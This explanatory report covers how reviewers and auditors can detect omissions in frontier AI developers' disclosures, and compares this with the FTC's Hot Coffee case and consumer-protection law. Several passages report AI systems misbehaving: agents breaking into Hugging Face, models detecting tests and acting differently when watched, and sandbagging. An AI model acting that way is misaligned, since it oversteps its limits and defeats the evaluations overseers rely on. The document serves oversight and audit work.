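California and New York define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. Brundage and colleagues define it by performance, including any system no more than a year behind the best. An outsider can estimate performance by testing a model, but needs the developer's records to check how much computing power was used to train it.

Neither definition helps if the developer never mentions the model. A reviewer who sees only products on sale can't know whether staff are using a stronger model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal models and how it allocates computing power. Auditors can check a developer's list of models against the allocation records, because a training run large enough to produce a frontier model should show up in them.

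### Agreeing access

The developer and the reviewer negotiate how long the reviewer gets, what it may see and what it may publish. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio got only four days with OpenAI's Astra model and cut the scope of its assessment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, said that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this.

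Some rules help reviewers judge whether a disclosure is complete. SecureBio disclosed its short window under AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum working conditions that also asks evaluators about conflicts of interest. In Europe, developers that sign the Code of Practice must ensure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Starting on 1 January 2028, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries.

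The kind of access a reviewer gets determines which omissions it can find.

| Access | What a reviewer can find | What a reviewer can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What customers can get the model to do, and ways past its filters | Abilities behind the filters; models not on sale |
| Model without safeguards | Hazardous abilities that the filters hide | Tests the company ran and left out; accidents during internal use |
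| Internal records | Unreported results, incidents, and gaps between policy and practice | Events nobody recorded; files the company withheld |
| Staff | Disagreements, informal decisions, and where to look in the records | Anything staff don't know or are afraid to say |

Testing a model without safeguards gives the best evidence of what it can do, but it doesn't show how the company behaved. After OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examine its internal records. Their report shed light on the scale of the attack and how far the agents had misbehaved, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a republished NPR story. Testing through the public interface could not have reconstructed those events. The researchers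 called their investigation "brief".

Records differ in sensitivity too. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) sort the information auditors might see into four groups: structural (such as safety policies and organisation charts), procedural (such as internal reports), operational (such as interviews and incident records) and technical (such as logs and code). Technical information supports the strongest conclusions and does the most damage if it leaks. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving only some auditors the most sensitive material, having auditors work in a "clean room", or limiting how long and how fast they can read. These measures address companies' reasonable fear of leaks, but a reading limit could also stop an auditor from finding a problem in millions of log entries.

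### Why a test gives a lower bound

If a model completes a hazardous task in a sound test, the reviewer knows it can do the task under those conditions, but if it fails, the reviewer knows only that the methods testers tried did not work. A model's full ability is the highest score that any elicitation method could produce. Testers try only some of those methods, so their best result can't exceed the model's full ability and may fall below it.

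A model can also fail a test by chance. Suppose a model fails all 100 independent attempts at a task. A model with a true success rate of 3% would do this about one time in 20 (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), so the test rules out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 3%. With no successes in *n* attempts, the limit is roughly 3/*n*. This limit applies only to the tools and instructions used in the test, and better ones could raise the success rate.

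A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how much a result can depend on the model and the conditions. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in, and told models to take control of its research systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. It called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026), and noted that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve them.

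The floor applies to the simulated network, which differs from real companies' networks. Zero Energy had automated protection but nobody watching for intruders, and AISI had turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The test is strong evidence that these models can do original security research without help, but much weaker evidence of how often they would break into a company with a well-staffed security team.

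A score can also overstate ability if the developer trained the model on the test questions. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the networking company Cisco, raised this possibility in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) about cybersecurity tests on which every model scores about 95%. Even without such training, a test that every model nearly passes can't show which one is more dangerous. Reviewers have to keep writing harder tests, which takes time. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and a model solved it on its first use.

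### When the model suspects a test

Models now often suspect that testers are watching them. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that people are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. AISI's pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

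Anthropic has measured how often suspicion of being tested shapes its models' behavior. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal states and scored whether the model treated a situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 reached the reporting threshold in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objected that the company gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed what the model did. A reader who learns that suspicion influenced many choices, but not whether it made them better or worse, can't correct for it. A reviewer can identify this omission from the developer's own report and ask the developer to fix it.

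A model that thinks it is being tested may not behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reason about the test they are in respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so such tests may be more reliable for ranking models than for predicting how often a given model will misbehave.

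Tests of dangerous capabilities have a different weakness. A model can't fake a working cyberattack, but it can deliberately underperform, which researchers call "sandbagging". According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but that there was not yet evidence of a model attempting it spontaneously. That finding dates from the end of 2025, so it doesn't rule out sandbagging by the much more capable models that reviewers examine now. The possibility of sandbagging is one more reason to treat a failed test as weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. A reviewer should be especially wary if a model does badly on a hazardous task but well on harmless tasks that need the same skills.

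### Comparing results and settling disputes

A reviewer's results help most when they are higher than the developer's. Tern-2, the invented model in the worked submission above, wrote working attacks for 31% of 200 software flaws when given tools and repeated attempts, but its evasive developer reported only the figure of under 5% from a weaker test. A reviewer could pick 50 of the flaws at random and rerun them under the stronger conditions. They would expect about two successes if the reported figure reflected the model's full ability, and about 15 if the candid entry was right. A result near 15 would expose the omission.

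A reviewer's score that is lower than the developer's is weak evidence that the disclosure is complete. The developer's staff know the model well and may have spent months eliciting its abilities, while the reviewer may have had a week. Comparing scores works only if the reviewer elicits the model's abilities at least as well as the developer did. Reviewers can often more easily ask for a list of every test the developer ran and check it against the logs. If the disclosure covers six tests and the logs show nine, the developer has to explain the other three, whatever the scores were.

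Companies will dispute some findings, and sometimes they will be right. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors, without letting them influence the conclusions. METR tried something similar in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models. According to a summary of METR's posts, the companies also let the evaluators read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence. METR gave each company a private report. The companies could then decide which pieces of their non-public evidence METR could publish, but had no editorial control.

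A company that can veto evidence can still weaken a report, because readers are less likely to accept conclusions without the supporting evidence. METR partly addressed this by stating that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers therefore have to trust METR, rather than the companies, on that point.

Disagreements over judgement are harder to resolve, for example when a company says that a reviewer's test was unrealistic. The AI industry has no appeal body for these disputes. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and government would give final approval to its standards.

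### Keeping tests secret

Reviewers have good reason to keep their tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model on them, or train it to recognise the test and behave differently during it, as Volkswagen's software did with emissions tests. A reader made this point in a comment on *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, a post in which the AI critic Gary Marcus welcomed the Hassabis proposal and called for transparency and independence. The reader concluded that tests would have to be secret and changeable, and that some people would see them as "unaccountable and corrupt".

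Both concerns are fair, but they apply to different parts of a test. A reviewer could publish the fields it tests, the amount of effort it allows and the threshold for each result while keeping the tasks private, just as an exam board can publish its syllabus and pass mark but not its questions. A developer would then know in advance what standard its model had to meet. The reviewer could also release retired tasks for others to check, unless they would help an attacker.

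A developer that fails on a secret task still can't contest the result without seeing the task. Showing the developer the task may spoil it for later use, a serious loss when a test like Zero Energy takes months to build. An outside referee who can see the tasks, such as the proposed auditor of auditors, would protect developers from arbitrary results without giving them the answers. Secrecy is hardest to defend when the same officials write the tests, keep them classified and decide what happens to a model that does badly, because then nobody outside can tell a poor test from a political decision.

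### What a finding should say

Reviewers could report "no omissions found" after spending a few days with a public chatbot or a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell the difference.

| Level | Basis for the auditor's conclusions | Status in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly covers a particular system | Best current practice; the starting point for all frontier AI |
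| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and wider checks on systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception | Not yet feasible |

Under this scheme, a clean AAL-1 report can give some confidence that a cooperative company hasn't overlooked something, but it is little evidence that a company isn't hiding a capability. Even AAL-2 wouldn't rule out concealment, although the greater access would make it harder.

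The proposed reports would follow a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full version, and everyone else would get a summary or redacted copy. Auditors would also list the conditions their conclusions depend on, so that readers know when a finding no longer holds.

Gomez and colleagues judge that audits of a model give the most direct evidence on dangerous capabilities but lose their value fastest, because new ways around safeguards keep appearing. Audits of surrounding systems, such as access controls and logging, last longer, and audits of how a company makes decisions last longest. A good report on completeness needs all three kinds of audit, each dated separately, because the controls that let a company notice a dangerous capability may remain sound long after the list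 of its models' abilities is out of date.

### Who pays the reviewer?

Accountants have long faced this problem. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) describe how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud. They warn that small AI assessors can become dependent on a single developer, and that assessors may own shares in the companies they examine or hope to work there later.

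The best experimental evidence on auditors' pay comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants, 233 of which were randomly chosen for a new system. The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

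Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit. For particulate matter, they reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the central pool, the repeat measurements or the accuracy bonus. It also took place where a regulator could punish polluters. Still, auditors in the same market reported much more honestly after the rules changed, so it is hard to argue that professional pride alone is enough to ensure this. Repeat measurements carry over to AI fairly well, since a second team can rerun a sample of capability tests,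 but judgements about a company's culture or decisions are much harder to check this way.

Most AI evaluators work under a system closer to Gujarat's old one, because the developer chooses them and sets the terms. METR is a partial exception. It says it takes no payment from AI companies, and by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to CNBC (2026). But METR disclosed that working with unreleased models, and getting products without paying for all the computing power it uses, gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It also shares an office building with some of their staff. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in comments to CNBC whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report.

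Finding reviewers with no ties may be impossible for now. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring auditors to disclose financial relationships, using standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and making people wait before they move between auditing and industry. These measures would help, but none of them changes who pays the auditors. The Accord leaves each company to choose its own auditor, and its text doesn't cover payment.

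### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and talk directly to employees. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

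Embedded evaluators could be much better placed to judge completeness than evaluators who run a short test before release. Someone who is present when staff first see a worrying result will notice if it is later left out of the report. An embedded evaluator could also learn about a model before anyone decides whether to submit it for review. How much of this reaches the public depends on terms that did not exist when Anthropic made the announcement, and the company acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

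More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter on the day of the announcement calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wrote that evaluators should not have other significant business with frontier AI companies or accept payment that depends on their findings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture appears to fail the first condition because it also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, citing urgency, but says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, which would bring the arrangement closer to the Gujarat reform.

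ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reported that Anthropic expects developers to use several evaluators at once, and that Accenture will work with other developers. Several evaluators who can compare notes would be harder to mislead than one. Anthropic has also discussed embedding evaluators from METR, which would use its own money. By early December OpenAI had announced that it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluation, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*.

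### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI's plans had already run into a dispute over what its staff may tell evaluators. At the start of October 2026 the company dismissed three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the main technical contact for the outside reviewers. He wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally, without details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which The Indian Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied ever sharing its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI had fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once had access to it for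 work and had been unable to get that access removed from her account.

OpenAI rejects the three researchers' account. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The company told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, that it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' published letter, and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

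Outsiders can't settle this from the public statements. OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, citing the privacy of employment matters, and the former employees' accounts of their exit conversations give only their side. A company has to be able to discipline someone who leaks secrets, and working with an evaluator doesn't give an employee permission to share everything.

The dismissals could make future reviews less informative even if OpenAI's account is correct. Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their phones for messages to outside groups, CNBC reported. Employees who are afraid may answer an evaluator's direct questions but volunteer nothing else, so the evaluator would find only the omissions they already suspected. A written agreement on what staff may tell evaluators, visible to both groups,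 would reduce the problem. So would a rule that the company must give the evaluator its reasons, in confidence, before it disciplines an employee over contact with that evaluator.

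## What happened when a game publisher hid content from its rating board?

In October 2004 Rockstar Games, a subsidiary of the publisher Take-Two Interactive, released *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* with a sex scene on the disc that players could not reach in normal play. The ESRB, the video game industry's rating board, had rated the game without knowing the scene was there. The federal case that followed is the main American precedent on companies that omit something from a submission to a self-regulatory body.

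### From submission to recall

The companies sent their materials to ESRB around 12 September 2004. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2006), they did not mention a set of unused "skins", image files that made female characters nude, or an unfinished mini-game in which the player controlled the main character during simulated sex. Rockstar had cut the mini-game from play but left its code on the disc. On 23 September ESRB rated the game M (Mature 17+), with notes for violence, language, drugs and "Strong Sexual Content". In January 2005 it reissued the same rating for the PC and Xbox versions.

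The PC version went on sale on 7 June 2005. Two days later a programmer posted a program called Hot Coffee, which unlocked the mini-game. An update on 11 June put the nude skins on the female characters, who had been clothed until then. Within weeks console players could reach the same scenes with extra hardware, special software and codes.

Rockstar first blamed outsiders. In a statement quoted in Game Developer's *Rockstar Issues Official Statement On 'Hot Coffee' Mod*, the company called the mod "the work of a determined group of hackers" who had altered the game's source code. It also said it was confident the M rating was correct, WorthPlaying reported on 13 July. A week later ESRB (2005) announced that the scenes were on the discs of all three versions "in a fully rendered, unmodified form".

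Take-Two then admitted that its designers had made the hidden scenes. A spokesman compared the game to a canvas on which a painter had covered one picture with another, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hidden Sex Scenes Spark Furor Over Video Game*. In its announcement to investors the same day, Take-Two (2005) still attributed the new rating to "an unauthorized third party modification". Outsiders had written the modification, and players needed it to see the scenes, but the original explanation was false about who had created the scenes.

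The ESRB replaced the M rating with AO (Adults Only 18+) and added a note for nudity. The recommended age rose by only one year, and the box had already warned of strong sexual content, but most retailers refused to sell AO games. Wal-Mart, which accounted for as much as 20% of US video game sales, began removing the game from its shelves that day. Take-Two had to relabel or recall its unsold stock and offer PC owners a patch that disabled Hot Coffee. It released an M-rated edition without Hot Coffee in September.

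Take-Two put the cost of returns at $24.5 million, according to the FTC. Analysts had estimated about $40 million in lost sales. By the time of the recall, customers worldwide had bought more than 12 million copies. New stickers could not be added to those copies, and the patch helped only PC owners who installed it.

ESRB also began requiring publishers to disclose any locked content that bore on the rating, or remove it from the disc. In *Testimony of ESRB President Patricia Vance*, Vance (2006) told Congress that no rating system could have discovered the scenes before release. That is probably true when raters watch a video the publisher supplies. But a hobbyist unlocked the scenes two days after the PC version went on sale, so a skilled examiner with the game's files might well have found them.

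### Why content that players couldn't reach still counted

The FTC investigated after the House of Representatives passed a resolution asking it to. Its staff reviewed thousands of internal documents and questioned company officials under oath. The FTC then charged the companies with deceiving buyers, not ESRB.

The game's boxes, discs, magazine advertisements and television commercials carried the M symbol, and many also carried the content notes and the words "CONTENT RATED BY ESRB". The FTC said this amounted to a claim, express or implied, that ESRB had rated what was in the game. But the disc held material that ESRB had never seen. That material could change the rating, and later did, so the FTC argued that it would have mattered to many buyers, particularly parents, and that advertising the rating without disclosing the material was deceptive.

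This theory applied even though ordinary players could not reach the scenes. The FTC described the skins as "potentially viewable" and the mini-game as "potentially playable", and selling discs that contained both was enough. The new rating also gave the FTC unusually clear evidence that the omission mattered.

The companies had a reasonable defence, based on facts in the FTC's own complaint. Before July 2005, ESRB's published rules covered content that players could unlock with cheat codes, but they did not say that publishers had to disclose unused skins or code that nobody could play without modifying it. The FTC brought the case anyway, though it did not allege that the companies had intended to deceive anyone. A company can therefore comply with a rating body's published rules and still be charged with misleading customers about what the rating covered.

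No court tested this reasoning, because the companies settled without admitting to breaking the law. The case is therefore good evidence of how the FTC reads the statute but much weaker evidence of how a judge would rule. A judge might have doubted that a reasonable parent takes "content rated by ESRB" to cover files that the game never runs.

### The 2006 consent order

The FTC voted 5–0 to accept the settlement in June 2006 and made it final on 17 July. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2006) put three main duties on the companies, covering all their games:

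- They had to disclose content relevant to the rating on packaging and in advertising, unless they had already disclosed it sufficiently to the rating body.
- They could not misrepresent a game's rating or content notes.
- They had to maintain "a comprehensive system reasonably designed to ensure" that they reviewed all of a game's content when preparing a submission.

The first duty gave the companies a strong reason to be candid with ESRB, because otherwise they would have to advertise the hidden material to everyone. The third addressed a weakness that industry analyst Michael Pachter had pointed out when the scandal broke. He assumed that a maverick developer had put the scenes in, and he blamed managers for having no system to vet their games.

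The order defined "content" as any software in a game that could produce scenes, images, words or sounds, even if the companies had disabled it or did not mean players to reach it. Content was relevant to the rating if it would probably change the rating or the notes.

The companies paid no fine. Lydia Parnes, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told a House hearing on 14 June that the agency had no statutory authority to impose civil penalties for what Rockstar had done. Representative Fred Upton, who had introduced the House resolution, complained that the consequences "aren't even a slap on the wrist", according to the transcript in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Violent and Explicit Video Games* (2006).

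Each later breach of the order could cost up to $11,000. Parnes said the FTC might count breaches by the day or perhaps by the sale. A breach lasting 100 days would cost at most $1.1 million if counted by the day, but selling 100,000 copies would cost up to $1.1 billion if each sale counted. But nearly all the financial pressure over the original omission came from ESRB and the shops.

The order was due to end on 17 July 2026 unless the FTC had gone to court over a breach, but ESRB's rule on locked content has no end date. Four months after that date, on 19 November, Take-Two released *Grand Theft Auto VI*. Take-Two estimated the game's first-day retail sales at $3.79 billion, according to International Business Times' *GTA 6 Sales Smash Records With $3.79 Billion on Day One* (2026).

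### Locked content and added content

Two later cases helped define what a maker has to answer for. In May 2006, the ESRB raised the rating of *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion*, a fantasy game, from T (Teen 13+) to M (ESRB, 2006). The board's testers had found more detailed blood and gore than the developer, Bethesda Softworks, had shown in its submission. The PC disc also held a locked art file that let players see topless female characters if they used an outside tool. Vance testified that the gore was the main reason for the change.

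Bethesda accepted the new rating but disputed the criticism. In Game Developer's *Bethesda Issues Statement On Oblivion Re-Rating*, the company said there was no nudity without a third-party modification. It also said it had ticked "frequent", the strongest option on the form, for violence and blood, and had submitted a 60-page document listing explicit material. Both accounts of the gore could be true, because a publisher can accurately report how often blood appears and still leave raters with the wrong idea of how graphic it is.

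The other case also involved Rockstar. In 2007 hackers altered its horror game *Manhunt 2* to remove effects that blurred some of the violence. ESRB (2007) kept the M rating because the publisher had disclosed the scenes and players needed unauthorised software or hardware to see them unblurred.

| Game | What the maker shipped | What outsiders did | Had the maker disclosed it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
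| *San Andreas* | A disabled sex mini-game and nude skins | Unlocked the mini-game and applied the skins | No | M became AO |
| *Oblivion* | Detailed gore in ordinary play; a locked topless skin on PC | Made the topless skin usable; the gore needed no change | Not fully | T became M |
| *Manhunt 2* | Violent scenes with blurring effects | Removed the blurring | Yes | M stayed |

These decisions depend on whether the maker shipped the material or users added it. The FTC's order excluded games that consumers or other third parties had altered, so a publisher would have to disclose nude characters it left on the disc but not ones that a player drew and added. In *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2006), its written evidence to the same House hearing, the FTC also kept its discussion of modifications that add material separate from its discussion of disabled material that modders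 make playable. ESRB told parents that it could not consider players' modifications because the players create them.

Publisher content and modder content can be hard to separate. In the second version of Hot Coffee, the modder combined the mini-game and the skins, which Rockstar had left separately on the disc. Rockstar had not made that exact scene, but it had supplied every part that the ESRB objected to. *Manhunt 2* also shows that a publisher can keep a game's rating after outsiders expose material it shipped, provided it told the board about the material first.

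### From a locked file to a latent capability

A dangerous ability behind a safeguard resembles the disabled mini-game. Someone who gets around Claude Fable 5's blocks on hacking requests unlocks an ability that Anthropic knowingly shipped. A developer could blame hackers, as Rockstar did, and be right that they defeated the filter, but the ability would already have been in the model.

Further training by users is harder to classify. If someone trains a downloadable model on a large specialist biology dataset, much of the new ability may come from the data, so the ability resembles a character that a player drew. If a short round of training only stops the model from refusing, the result resembles Hot Coffee. Many cases will fall in between, such as when a user gives a model better tools and thousands of attempts.

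Testers could estimate how much the user contributed by giving the same data or tools to a weaker model. If the weaker model does just as well, the user's data or tools probably supplied most of the ability, but if it fails, the original model probably contributed something important. The result would be a matter of degree, whereas the ESRB could confirm that the file was on the disc.

The analogy fails more seriously when the developer doesn't know about the ability. Rockstar's designers had made the mini-game, and the company could have listed every file on the disc before submitting it. An AI developer can also list a model's files, but they consist mostly of numbers, and the list wouldn't show what the model can do. The developer has to find abilities by testing, which can miss some. A list of what Anthropic had deliberately trained Mythos Preview to do would have left out its hacking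 skill.

ESRB's choice for publishers, to disclose content or remove it, also works less well for AI. Take-Two was selling a version of *San Andreas* without the scenes about two months after the recall. An AI developer can add a filter in that time, but deleting a dangerous ability is probably much harder when it comes from general skill at coding and reasoning, and doing so could make the model worse at the work customers pay for.

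An AI developer therefore could not meet a duty to review "all content." The order's requirement of a reasonably designed system applies better to AI, because a reviewer can check how thoroughly the developer searched and whether it reported what it found. A developer that hid a known result would be in much the same position as Rockstar, while one that searched seriously and missed a capability would not. A developer that avoided looking would be harder to judge, since there might be no record of what it could have found.

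The order also depended on a rating scale that Rockstar could not change. The FTC could say that the hidden scenes mattered because ESRB's categories put them in "Adults Only". Most AI models have no outside grade that an undisclosed ability could change. The nearest equivalent is the developer's own threshold. A reviewer could ask whether the missing result would have put the model over that threshold, but the developer can redefine it.

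## When does hiding an AI capability break consumer-protection law?

American companies have no general duty to tell consumers everything a product can do, so silence alone is often lawful. A developer that hides a dangerous capability breaks consumer-protection law most clearly when it has told buyers something, in words or through a label, that the hidden capability makes misleading. Silence about a serious enough danger can still be "unfair", but regulators find that harder to prove.

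### The tests for deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) explained that it looks for three things in a deception case:

- a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers;
- consumers who are interpreting it reasonably in the circumstances; and
- a point that is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

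The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. It considers the overall impression an advertisement leaves, so accurate fine print may not correct a misleading headline. It also reads a claim as the intended audience would, so it assumes more expertise when a security claim is aimed at network administrators than when the same claim appears on television.

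The FTC presumes that safety claims and anything else a company states outright are material, because companies rarely advertise things that buyers ignore. It added that another agency's finding about a product may be material, which could cover a bad result in a federal test of an AI model. A federal appeals court cited this approach with approval in a 1992 case over Kraft's advertising, according to a legal outline by the ANA (2025), the American advertisers' association.

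Advertisers also need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, which matters when a developer has avoided looking for a capability. If the developer tried ten times to make a model break into a program, failed, and then advertised the model as unable to hack, the claim could be deceptive even if everyone at the company believed it.

The unfairness test, which the FTC set out in 1980 and Congress wrote into the statute in 1994, is harder to meet than the deception test. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided, and the injury must outweigh any benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC doesn't weigh benefits in deception cases because it thinks deception has none.

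### Silence and the International Harvester case

The leading FTC decision on silence concerns farm tractors. International Harvester built about 1.3 million petrol tractors after 1939, with the fuel tank close to the engine. If an operator loosened the cap while the fuel was hot, petrol could shoot out and catch fire. In one company test, the petrol reached 20 feet. According to the FTC's *International Harvester Co* (1984), the company knew of a pattern of accidents by 1955. At least one person died and eleven others were burned.

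Harvester was slow to warn people. In 1958 it described the hazard in a memo to dealers, who generally didn't pass such memos on. From 1963 it told operators in the manuals for new tractors not to open a hot tank, but didn't explain why. In 1976 it introduced a warning decal, but it made only 980 petrol tractors after that. In 1980 it wrote to about 630,000 customers, explained the danger and offered a free cap that prevented it.

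An administrative judge found the company's silence both deceptive and unfair. The FTC's commissioners agreed only that it was unfair, and their explanation still defines the difference between deception and unfairness.

The commissioners treat a half-truth as deceptive. Advertisements for the tonic Geritol, for example, claimed that it relieved tiredness but left out that most tiredness has causes the tonic can't treat. Silence can also be deceptive when the circumstances imply a claim. A shop misleads buyers if it sells a rebuilt television tube as if it were new, even if it never says so. Offering goods for sale also implies that they are reasonably fit for use and free of gross safety hazards.

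A pure omission occurs when a seller says nothing about a subject and the circumstances give that silence no meaning. The commissioners would not call this deceptive, even if the seller could correct a buyer's mistaken belief. They reasoned that people can be wrong about an unlimited number of things, so treating pure omissions as deceptive would force sellers to fill every advertisement with disclaimers. They also thought that pure omissions often aren't deliberate, so they could not presume that requiring disclosure would do more good than harm.

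Harvester's silence was not deceptive, because the tractors were reasonably fit for farm work. Fewer than one in 100,000 was known to have injured someone in a fuel-geyser accident. The silence was unfair, however, because the injuries were severe, the 1980 warning programme cost only about $2.8 million, and farmers who had never heard of fuel geysers had little reason to take the advice about the cap seriously.

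A new AI model has no 40-year accident record, and the commissioners wrote that without one they would estimate the risk from the best indirect evidence available. For a frontier model, much of that evidence would be capability evaluations, most of them held by the developer.

### A false submission behind a public label

When Take-Two hid content from the ESRB, the FTC treated the rating on the box as a claim to buyers. Tern-2's invented developer could mislead buyers in the same way if it sent a rating body the score of under 5% from its weaker hacking test and left out the 31% from the stronger one. If the body then graded the model "low cyber risk" and the company put that grade on its website, the company would have given buyers a false impression of the model's safety, even though the rating body chose the words.

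Most AI reviews, including the Accord's audits, produce no such label. A developer that misleads a private auditor has not yet told consumers anything. It would probably mislead them if it then advertised its models as "independently audited", because a reasonable buyer would assume that the auditor had seen the important results. Lying to federal testers carries a separate risk, because knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime even if no consumer hears it.

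A certifier can also be liable for its own claims. TRUSTe sold privacy seals for websites to display and told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year. In 2014 the FTC charged that TRUSTe had skipped the yearly check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled and paid $200,000. The FTC did not have to show that any certified website had mishandled personal data, because the charge concerned TRUSTe's claim about its own checks.

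An AI standards body that advertised regular retests but didn't carry them out would run the same risk. The FTC's powers mainly cover businesses, but the Supreme Court held in 1999 that they also reach a nonprofit association that provides substantial economic benefits to its for-profit members. The authority that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning would probably qualify. A charity that tests models independently might not, so the FTC could find it easier to police the industry's own certifier than an outside one.

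### A safety claim that omits a known hazard

From late 2008 Volkswagen sold more than 550,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, some of the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. The FTC sued in March 2016 over what Volkswagen had told buyers, including its "clean diesel" campaign, while environmental regulators dealt with the cheating on tests. By 2020 buyers had received more than $9.5 billion under the resulting settlements.

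AI models can also recognise tests, though usually nobody has written software to make them do so. Deception law does not require intent, so the absence of such software wouldn't protect a developer that advertised test results as a guide to real use while knowing that they weren't. Publishing the weakness helps because it gives readers a reason to discount the results. Anthropic did this when it reported how often the suspicion of being tested had shaped Mythos 5.2's choices.

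A developer can also deceive customers with accurate numbers. If Tern-2's developer repeated to customers the claim from its evasive submission that a score of under 5% put the model well below its threshold, this would be a half-truth much like those in the Geritol advertisements.

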